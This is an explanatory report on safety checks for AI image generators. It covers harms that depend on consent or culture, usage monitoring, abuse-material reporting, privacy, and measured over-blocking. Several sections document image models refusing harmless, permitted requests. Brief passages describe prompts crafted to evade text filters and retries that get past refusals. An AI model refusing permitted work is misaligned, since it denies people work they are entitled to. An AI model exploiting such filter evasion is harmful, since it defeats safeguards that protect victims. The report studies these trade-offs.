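Even completely removing a concept from a model would not suit rules that depend on context, such as OpenAI's allowance for hateful symbols in educational material. A model that can draw a swastika for a history textbook's chapter on Nazi propaganda can also draw one for a recruitment poster, and removing that ability would prevent both uses.

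## When neither prompt nor picture shows the harm

Some pictures do harm only because of who appears in them, how somebody presents them or who sees them. A history textbook and a recruitment poster, for example, could use the same picture of a swastika. The argument against prompt filters began from the premise that whether an image violates a policy depends on what it shows, which holds for gore or nudity in general but not for these pictures.

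Consent is the clearest case. A woman could request a realistic picture of herself in underwear for a modelling portfolio, and a former partner could request the same picture to humiliate her. The prompts and images could be identical, and neither would show whether she had agreed.

A generated photograph of a flooded hospital can illustrate a novel or circulate as news of a disaster that never happened. People usually add the false caption after the picture has left the image service.

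Whether a picture is harmful can also depend on who sees it. In parts of East Asia, a man's green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful, so a picture of a man in a green hat beside his wife and her colleague is insulting there, though it would be ordinary in most other countries.

OpenAI warned in its card for Images 2.5 that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. The company's monitor can catch an edit if the wording of the request reveals a hostile purpose. But when a user uploads a stranger's photograph and politely asks for different clothes, the request gives the monitor little evidence of hostile intent.

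### A minimum error for image checks

Let $h$ be the share of an image's uses that are harmful. A check that examines only the image has to treat all of those uses alike, so its error rate on that image is at least

$$\min(h, 1-h).$$

One image can have both harmless and harmful uses, just as one prompt can produce both harmless and harmful images depending on the seed. If 100 people request the same portrait and ten of them lack the subject's consent, a filter that allows it is wrong ten times and a filter that blocks it is wrong 90 times. A better image classifier would not reduce these errors, because the portrait is the same in every case.

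An operator can avoid this limit by basing the rule on what the image shows, for example by refusing every realistic nude. The operator can then tell from the image whether the rule applies, but also refuses people who had permission.

For pictures that pose as news, the operator can instead mark the file. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The watermark is a backup because metadata is easily lost, for instance in a screenshot. A newsroom that checks for these marks can learn that an apparent photograph of a flood came from a generator. The marks do not help with consent, and they protect only people who check for them or use a platform that does.

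### CuRSE-Bench and local meanings

In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) studied harm that depends on the audience. Their benchmark, from November, contains 10,709 culture-specific prompts, each describing a scene that looks ordinary in most of the world but has a harmful meaning in one of six regions. Another 2,648 control prompts describe harm that anyone would recognise, such as a robbery at gunpoint. The prompts cover ten types of harm, including hate, mockery, fraud, and political and religious offence.

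The researchers built the culture-specific set in four stages:

1. A language model drafted entries that each linked a symbol, gesture or practice to its harmful meaning in one region. Every entry needed at least two independent documented sources, such as catalogues of hate symbols, legal records or scholarly books.
2. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked every entry, and both had to accept it. Their agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.73. The team removed entries whose meaning was in dispute.
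3. A language model turned the remaining 1,452 entries into everyday scenes, about seven per entry. It discarded drafts that altered the symbol, explained its meaning or drifted to another type of harm.
4. Students screened the prompts, and native speakers from outside the research team then reviewed every prompt that remained. The team dropped any that the native speakers did not confirm as harmful.

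Twenty-six unpaid volunteers did the final review. Some countries had only one reviewer, including India and Brazil.

To score the prompts, the researchers used seven versions of one language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Each version received a description of the scene and a type of harm, and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene was an example of that harm. Six versions played an anthropologist specialising in one of the regions and had a paragraph of regional knowledge. The seventh, the culture-blind judge, had neither the role nor the paragraph.

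On culture-specific prompts, the judge for the relevant region gave an average score of 7.74 and the culture-blind judge gave 6.92, a gap of 0.82 points. On the controls, the gap was −0.02, so the regional judges were not simply harsher about everything.

| Region | Culture-specific prompts | Score from the region's own judge | Gap to the culture-blind judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,553 | 7.52 | 1.25 |
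| East Asia | 1,690 | 7.31 | 0.95 |
| Middle East | 1,533 | 7.17 | 0.95 |
| South Asia | 1,988 | 8.10 | 0.73 |
| South America | 1,893 | 8.17 | 0.63 |
| Europe | 2,052 | 7.93 | 0.55 |

Jang and colleagues attribute the small European gap to far-right codes that are known worldwide, and the large North American gap to obscure numbers and symbols. Political content had a clear gap in all six regions, while the gap for self-harm and fraud was close to zero or negative.

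The culture-blind judge still detected harm in the culture-specific prompts, scoring them 6.92 on average, compared with 6.65 for the controls. It had been told which type of harm to look for, which a moderator on a live service would not be, so the researchers expect an ordinary check to miss more than the gap between the two judges suggests. The gap also does not show how often regional knowledge would change a decision. For example, an operator who blocked everything scoring above 5 would block the average culture-specific prompt with either judge.

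#### Knowledge or instructions

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers instructed the judges. In a pilot with 120 prompts, they told every judge to consider coded or cultural meanings and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The gap was −0.10 with these instructions and 0.59 without them. The researchers used the version without them for the main test because they thought the hint about coded meanings had helped the culture-blind judge. An operator might therefore recover some of the missed harm by adding that hint.

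Another experiment tested whether regional knowledge matters. The East Asian judge averaged 7.67 on its region's prompts with its own paragraph of knowledge, 7.45 with no paragraph and 7.16 with the European one. Because the score fell with the wrong knowledge, playing an expert is not enough to produce the effect. But the right knowledge added only about 0.2 points, much less than East Asia's gap of 0.95 in the main test. The rest of that gap may come from the judge's role and instructions.

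On the East Asian prompts, seven of eight other language models also showed a larger gap for culture-specific prompts than for controls. With GPT-5.5, for example, the gap was 0.58 for culture-specific prompts and 0.25 for controls.

#### Results for existing moderators

Jang and colleagues also ran prompts through safety filters that developers already use. The table gives the share that each passed.

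| Filter | Culture-specific prompts passed | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image filters of five generators | 94.4% to 97.8% | 83.6% to 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, a text moderator from Meta | 45.6% | 49.5% |

The five generators' filters passed an average of 96.3% of a sample of the culture-specific prompts, but they also passed most of the controls, so culture could account for about 6 to 11 percentage points of that rate. Stable Diffusion's checker detects little besides sexual content, so it would be as likely to miss a robbery as a coded insult.

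Llama Guard blocked slightly more of the culture-specific prompts than of the controls, the opposite of what we would expect if it had a cultural blind spot. Jang and colleagues point instead to its results by type of harm. It blocked only 37.1% of the prompts about religious offence, where the meaning often lies entirely in a symbol. But the benchmark has no controls for religious offence, so Llama Guard may be weak on religion in general. The evidence for a cultural blind spot is stronger for the language-model judges than for the moderators.

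#### Language models as regional judges

A service could use regional judges like these to apply local standards, but the benchmark gives limited evidence that they would work well. The native speakers confirmed that each prompt was harmful but did not score its severity, so no one can tell from the data whether a regional judge's 7.74 is closer to local opinion than the culture-blind judge's 6.92.

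The benchmark also contains no harmless uses of the same symbols in the same region. One East Asian prompt describes a man in a dark suit bowing at a shrine gate, presumably alluding to politicians' visits to a Japanese shrine that honours war criminals among the war dead. But people bow at ordinary shrines every day, so a judge that flagged every such picture would do well on the benchmark while wrongly flagging many harmless pictures in Japan.

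Each region also combines places with different customs. Most of the East Asian prompts came from one locale, China, and the researchers grouped Pakistan with the Middle East because of its religion. For South America, they acknowledge that linking folk saints with crime may misrepresent a devotion whose followers are mostly law-abiding, and they call that part of the data provisional. All the prompts are in English, though many users would write in their own language.

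Choosing a judge by the user's location would create another problem, because a picture that passes the check in one region could offend people when somebody else posts it in another. The Asian and Middle Eastern judges scored European and North American prompts 0.19 points lower than the culture-blind judge did.

### What a record of use reveals

Usage monitoring links the requests from one account over time. This can provide evidence of what the user is trying to do, although it cannot establish consent or predict a caption. Ten blocked requests with slightly different wording are unlikely to be an accident. A set of uploaded photographs may show that someone keeps altering pictures of the same private person. A series of harmless-looking scenes may show one invented disaster from several angles.

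Suppose one user in 1,000 wants to pass off pictures as news, and such users are three times as likely as others to make a certain ambiguous request. One such request raises the probability that a user has this aim from 0.1% to 0.3%. Five raise it to about 20%, if each counts as independent evidence. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. Even at 20%, four out of five users who fit the pattern would be innocent, so an operator needs further review before acting.

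An uploaded image can show abuse that the prompt's text does not. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail, or who included such images in a fictional role-play. OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a technique called hash matching. It also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

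Monitoring is harder when people use the generator through another company's app, because OpenAI may see only the developer's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to include a stable identifier for each user in their requests. The developer can then trace abuse to a particular user, and that user's misuse is less likely to disrupt the whole app.

### Review, suspension and reporting

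OpenAI finds possible violations with classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and user reports. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (updated May 2026), staff may then review the flagged content. Penalties, which users can appeal, range from a warning to closing the account, depending on the severity, the law and the user's earlier violations.

OpenAI's 2025 policy was to ban anyone who tried to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit whose CyberTipline passes reports to the police. US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material once they become aware of it. OpenAI sends additional reports when it finds evidence that a child is still being abused.

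In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

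Suspending accounts limits how many times a user can try. Suppose the checks stop 95% of a user's violating requests, each independently of the others. After 20 attempts, the user has a 64% chance of having received at least one violating picture. If the operator suspends the account at the third block, the chance falls to 14%, because the user has to succeed within the first three attempts. A rule this simple would also suspend some heavy users whose harmless requests the checks had blocked by mistake.

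People still have to check the images that automated tools flag. Newsroom America reports early results from companies that tried OpenAI's new abuse-image classifier. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the classifier flagged 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool but found about as many abusive ones.

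Review that starts only after a classifier raises a flag also misses whatever the classifier misses. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed out that, by OpenAI's figures, the main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. They credited OpenAI with publishing the figures, since other makers of such classifiers do not.

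### How many reports companies make

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline from January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is 69% more reports than in the same months of 2025, when OpenAI made 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces.

The report totals include uploads and requests, and OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, so the totals can't be read as the number of offenders or generated images. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or some combination of these.

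The totals for the whole industry are even easier to misread. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) explained how the confusion arose. The reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, and companies ticked it for cases as different as a newly generated image, a text request and an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and its scan was deliberately over-inclusive, producing many false positives. News coverage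 had nevertheless presented the total as a huge number of generated abuse images.

Many reports are also of little use to investigators. NCMEC named 12 companies, including X.AI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, for which more than half of the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. It noted significant improvements at X.AI and Amazon in early 2026.

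Much less is known about suspensions for other misuse of image generators. OpenAI also reports its moderation in the European Union, where the rules cover many kinds of violation. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions for one piece of content. The totals therefore cannot show how many people lost access, or how many lost it for making deceptive or non-consensual pictures.

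### Where monitoring falls short

A pattern takes time to emerge, so monitoring often identifies users only after they have the picture. Closing the account prevents further requests but does not retrieve the file, so it cannot stop a fake nude already circulating at the victim's school.

Reports from victims and bystanders can catch what monitoring misses, but only if somebody acts on them. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers from ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test concerned text rather than images, and OpenAI may have reviewed some reports without replying.

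OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users open new accounts, and it has an investigations team that looks for them. In the example with three blocks per account, somebody who opened five accounts one after another would raise their chance of success from 14% to 54%. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share warning signs of child sexual exploitation, which could make it harder for an offender to move to another service.

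None of this works on a model run on a private computer, where no operator keeps a record. Services that exist to make abusive pictures have no reason to monitor for them either. NCMEC reports cases across the United States in which people, often classmates, used "nudify" apps to create and spread such images. Monitoring by a mainstream service may push determined users towards these alternatives, but it still stops people who would not bother to switch.

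### The privacy objection

To find patterns, an operator has to keep prompts, uploads and pictures and link them to accounts. Most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong, and some have made things they would not want a stranger to see. For example, a survivor of abuse might use the service to depict what happened to her and find that the system has flagged the picture for review. People who know that staff may look at their work might also avoid lawful but sensitive subjects.

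Governments can request stored records too. From January to June 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information about users and 28 emergency requests. These numbers cover all its products and are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The company can hand over only what it has kept. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* describes OpenAI's proposal to include users' prompts in reports to NCMEC. That would help investigators, but it would also send more of a wrongly suspected person's writing to the authorities.

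OpenAI replies that people review possible child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained experts on the responsible teams can access the information. It also advises developers to hash email addresses or usernames (convert them into codes) before sending them as identifiers. OpenAI can then link a person's requests without learning who the person is, and the developer can still identify the person if necessary.

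These measures limit how many people read private material, but not how much of it automated systems scan. The legal duty to report applies once a company knows of suspected abuse and does not specify how widely the company should search, so it is not a complete defence of monitoring either. The case for monitoring is strongest for severe harms that leave recognisable evidence, such as an upload that matches a known abuse image. It is weaker for a staged news photograph or a locally offensive symbol, because staff could read a user's whole history and still not know how the user meant to use the picture.

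## What blocking more costs

An operator who cannot tell how someone means to use a picture can refuse it to be safe, but this leads to over-blocking, which means refusing requests or images that the content policy allows. Whether a refusal counts as over-blocking depends on the policy. OpenAI tried to keep every public figure out of DALL·E 3's pictures, so refusing a caricature of a president was correct under its rules. In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, partly for satire and history, so the same refusal would then count as over-blocking. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by the company's head of model behaviour at the time, describes a shift from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm.

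Figures for over-blocking leave out harmless requests that the policy itself prohibits. OpenAI's 2025 image generator, for example, refused to imitate living artists. It would have refused a painter who wanted a pastiche of a colleague's work, even if the colleague had agreed, and no test would have counted that refusal as an error.

### Why over-blocking is measured less often

Wrongful refusals are harder to detect than violating images, which anyone who receives them can save, report or show to a journalist. A user who is wrongly refused has no image to show and may give up. If a prompt filter blocked the request, nobody can tell what the prompt would have produced without running it through the generator. Evaluators also need a set of requests that come close to breaking the rules but don't, and somebody has to decide which requests qualify.

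OpenAI's March 2025 card for its image generator gave rates for both missed violations and harmless pictures blocked by mistake, but its 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 gave rates only for missed violations. In the test of Images 2.5, OpenAI counted every blocked prompt under "Unsafe Generation Blocked", where a higher number is better, so a harmless picture blocked by mistake would have counted as a success.

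Some very low published false-positive rates are also misleading. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters for models that take pictures as input, discusses an earlier test with a rate of 0.0% to 0.4%. The designers of that test used only pictures that the filter had already classified as safe, and rewrote any prompt that caused a false alarm. A rate measured this way will be close to zero however often the filter raises false alarms in use.

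### The trade-off in OpenAI's March 2025 card

The system card for OpenAI's 2025 image generator gives the clearest published measurement of the drawbacks of extra blocking. Outside testers tried to make the system produce images that broke its rules, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It ran the test with only the automated checks on the prompt and the finished image, then again with the chat model also allowed to refuse. It repeated the comparison on conversations written by a model and on prompts that reflected real use.

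| Test | Violating results, checks only | With chat refusals | Wrongful refusals, checks only | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, all subjects | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Human testers, violent or hateful imagery | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Human testers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Model-written conversations, all subjects | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
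| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut violating results by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. If both rates cover the same conversations, the refusals blocked about five acceptable results for every violating one they prevented. The ratio was about three to one for violent or hateful imagery and more than eleven to one for the model-written conversations. These ratios are rough because OpenAI did not publish how many violating and acceptable requests each rate was based on.

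The tradeoff was milder on the realistic prompts. Wrongful refusals stayed below 1%, and their increase was about the same size as the drop in violating results. Testers trying to break a system make requests near the limits of the policy, where even a good check often errs, while most acceptable requests in ordinary use are far from those limits. OpenAI drew the realistic prompts from its safety categories, so the 7.1% does not measure how often ordinary users receive violating images.

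An added check tends to block more harmless requests per violating one than the first check does. Suppose 100 violating and 900 harmless requests pass through two checks in turn, each with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. The first stops 80 violating requests and 45 harmless ones, or roughly one harmless request for every two violating ones. Only 20 violating requests are left for the second, which stops 16 of them and about 43 more harmless ones, or nearly three harmless requests for every violating one.

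OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, reports both rates by subject. A blocked prompt produces no video to grade, so OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through a version of the model that refused nothing, graded the videos, and then tested which ones its checks would have blocked.

| Content | Violating videos caught | Acceptable videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
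| Nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Political persuasion that violates the policy | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

Self-harm had both the highest recall and the most wrongful blocks, as one would expect from a strict threshold. But the checks had higher recall and fewer wrongful blocks for extremism than for violence, so the differences come partly from how strict the threshold is and partly from some subjects being easier to judge.

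### When violations are rare

Even a filter with a low error rate can be wrong about most of what it blocks if few requests are violating. Let $v$ be the share of requests that are violating, $R$ the filter's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of its blocks that are right, its precision, is

$$\frac{vR}{vR + (1-v)f}.$$

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reported that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with the company's products. If each image is one request and one request in 1,000 is violating, that is about 3 million violating requests a week. A filter with a recall of 77%, roughly what OpenAI measured for the prompt check in standard mode of Images 2.0, would stop about 2.3 million of them. If its false-positive rate were 1%, it would also stop about 30 million harmless requests.

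| Violating requests | False-positive rate | Violating requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2.3 million | 30 million | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 million | 3 million | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 23 million | 30 million | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 million | 3 million | 7% |

Better recall would hardly increase the share of blocks that are correct. A filter that caught every violating request but kept the 1% false-positive rate would still be right about only 9% of its blocks. For half of the blocks to be right at one violation in 1,000 requests, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

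Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share of violating requests, and the recall was measured on prompts designed to be difficult. The assumed 1% is within the range of existing tools. Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety checkers on the same 7.94 million training images. Of the images LlavaGuard classified as safe, ShieldGemma flagged 1.2%, Stable Diffusion's checker 2.1% and Llama Guard 3 12.5%. Some of those flags may have been correct, and web photographs differ from generated pictures, but the choice of checker alone could change the number of wrongful blocks tenfold.

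An average of 1% also doesn't show how unevenly the mistaken refusals are distributed. A filter rarely refuses a request that is far from any prohibited subject, such as a picture of a birthday cake. If 5% of harmless requests come close to a prohibited subject and the filter mistakenly refuses only a fifth of those, the overall rate is 1%, but all the refusals affect people who work on such subjects.

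### How image generators treat requests that only sound harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless prompts, in image generators. Its 4,600 prompts cover nine categories, such as violence, self-harm, privacy and copyright. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft.

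A language model wrote most of the prompts by adapting questions that chatbots often wrongly refuse, then removed any it classified as harmful. When people checked 100 prompts per category, they agreed that at least 92% of those labelled harmless were harmless. The researchers then kept the prompts that Chameleon, an open model, often refused. They also had the language model write harmful counterparts to 1,800 of the prompts, and 1,785 of these counterparts passed the checks.

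The tests covered five systems. A result counts as safe in the table if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models judged the picture harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
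| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues compared the systems across broad groups of categories and found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety on harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is strong evidence that safer systems usually refuse more harmless prompts, but not always. The developers' version of DALL·E 3 was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts than either, which the researchers attribute to its language-model text filter.

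Which harmless prompts a system refused depended on its design. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on a check of the finished picture, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3.0% of those about copyright. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 91.0% of requests for public information about organisations. For illegal activities, both refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. One system refused a harmless prompt for a video game scene about planning a smuggling route but accepted the realistic version, so its strictness did not improve safety in this case.

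These rates come from five systems that are now old, tested on requests chosen because they provoke refusals. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Some of the other systems' refusals may also have prevented a real violation, because Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refused almost nothing, turned 10.8% of the "harmless" prompts into pictures that the vision-language models classified as harmful.

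### Who bears the cost

Medical and historical illustrators have to work close to prohibited subjects. The classifier that Park and colleagues tested flagged harmless terms from areas such as medical emergencies and historical conflict about eight times as often as ordinary ones. Game designers have the same trouble. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested AI tools for interactive stories and found that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. It also found that repeating a refused request sometimes worked, which suggests that some refusals are close to arbitrary.

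The closest figures for artists who work with the nude are those for sexual content. The four more heavily guarded systems in *OVERT* refused 34% to 68% of the harmless prompts in that category, and OpenAI's 2025 generator wrongly refused 11.6% of the human testers' acceptable requests. Neither test has separate figures for life drawings and other acceptable images, such as swimsuit advertisements.

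Developers have complained that OpenAI's checks block ordinary pictures of women. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person says they asked GPT Image 2 for six pictures of two women in leotards leading an aerobics programme and got none, although ChatGPT drew the same scene. Another reports trouble with a prompt for a woman getting ready for a party. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the thread tried the same prompts with men.

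There is reason to expect a real difference, though, because Hao and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was more likely to make a picture more sexual than its prompt when the subject appeared to be a woman. An accurate output check on such a generator will therefore reject more pictures of women. Even when a rejected picture is too sexual, the person may have asked only for a plain portrait, and they don't get one.

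Naming an ethnic or religious group can also raise the chance of a refusal. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several generators on 1,831 neutrally worded prompts for everyday scenes connected with known stereotypes, requesting three pictures for each prompt. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of the requests. The share was 44.0% for prompts related to race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions, and the prompts without a picture included some about Persian people and Bangladesh. GPT Image 2 returned nothing for only 0.3% of requests. Technical faults may explain some of the missing pictures, but they would be unlikely to vary so much by subject.

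One cause may be how text filters learn. OpenAI warns in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its moderation model may react to mentions of certain groups, because hateful training examples mention them so often. To counter this, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with a real group to make a hateful example and with an object, such as a black blanket, to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 such sentences raised an earlier version's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI says this reduced the bias to some degree.

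OpenAI reports that the current model is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, but gives no error rate for any of them. So people who write in less common languages cannot tell whether the filter refuses their harmless requests more often than those of English speakers.

### Refusing a prompt or rejecting a picture

Refusing a prompt blocks every picture it could have produced, while an output check rejects pictures one at a time. Suppose a prompt produces a violating picture one time in ten, and an output check catches 90% of violating pictures but wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. If people request 100 pictures with that prompt, refusing it blocks 10 violating pictures and 90 harmless ones. The output check blocks nine violating pictures and four or five harmless ones.

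A user whose picture the check rejects can also try another seed. In this example, two attempts give a 98% chance of at least one harmless picture, but double the small risk of seeing a violating one. This assumes that the check's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. Trying again will not help if the rejection is caused by something that every version of the scene contains, as may have happened with the aerobics programme.

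An output check can wrongly block more than a prompt filter does if it is badly tuned. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran two prompt filters and two image filters on *OVERT* and counted a block as wrong if GPT-4o judged the generated picture safe. The prompt filters wrongly blocked 0.83% (GuardT2I) and 16.75% (LatentGuard), and the image filters 10.47% (LLaVAGuard) and 31.42% (ImageGuard). But GuardT2I blocked 48% of everyday captions in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, so a false-positive rate means little without the threshold and recall that go with it.

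To compare detectors fairly, *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* set each one to a 5% false-positive rate. It tested them on five generators, with eight collections of prompts meant to produce nudity or violence. Three detectors that read the prompt caught 25% to 43% on average. The study's own method, which decides after 15 of 50 denoising steps, caught 92% to 96%, and Wukong caught 76% to 87%. Several of the collections consist of prompts written to get past text filters, which made the test especially hard for the detectors that read the prompt. Another detector that works during generation caught only 43% to 60%, so checking during generation does not guarantee a good result. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the study's method wrongly flagged 5.27% of harmless prompts from *OVERT*, hardly more than its rate on ordinary prompts.

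An operator can also repair a picture instead of rejecting it. SafeEditor, built by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, inspects a finished picture and redraws the unsafe parts, sometimes over several rounds. It refused only 0.13% of the safe pictures from *OVERT*, though this figure excludes harmless pictures that it altered unnecessarily. On prompts meant to produce unsafe content, it raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the results matched their prompts nearly as well as before. About one picture in 18 was still unsafe, so SafeEditor's output would need a further check.

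Changing the prompt before generation can lose some of what the user wanted. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74.0% to 3.0%, but only 44.0% of the reworded prompts kept the original meaning.

### Where heavy blocking is worth its price

An operator can reasonably accept far more wrongful blocks to prevent the gravest harms. Treating a missed sexual image of a child as 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block does not seem excessive, and an operator who does so should refuse any prompt with a violation probability above about one in 10,000. The policy allows no version of such an image, so the only requests wrongly blocked are harmless ones that resemble requests for it.

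In 2025, OpenAI prohibited edits to realistic photographs of children and tuned a classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. It tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children. Recall was 97% and precision was 80%, so the classifier identified about 1,080 of those pictures and wrongly flagged about 270 other images. A young-looking adult might therefore have been unable to edit a holiday photograph, though this is a small loss compared with the abuse the rule was meant to prevent.

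OpenAI also kept its strict biological safeguards for Images 2.5, although its tests put the model below the company's threshold for high capability. This caution has a greater downside because it also affects biology lessons.

If a picture could cause grave harm, weak evidence can be enough to justify refusing it, but closing an account or reporting someone to the police still calls for human review.

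Companies that buy a classifier for child abuse images often do not know what mistakes they are accepting. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some vendors train on real abuse images and others combine indirect signs, such as an estimate of age. The two approaches make different mistakes, and a buyer usually cannot find out which one a product uses or how its errors vary with a child's gender and skin tone.
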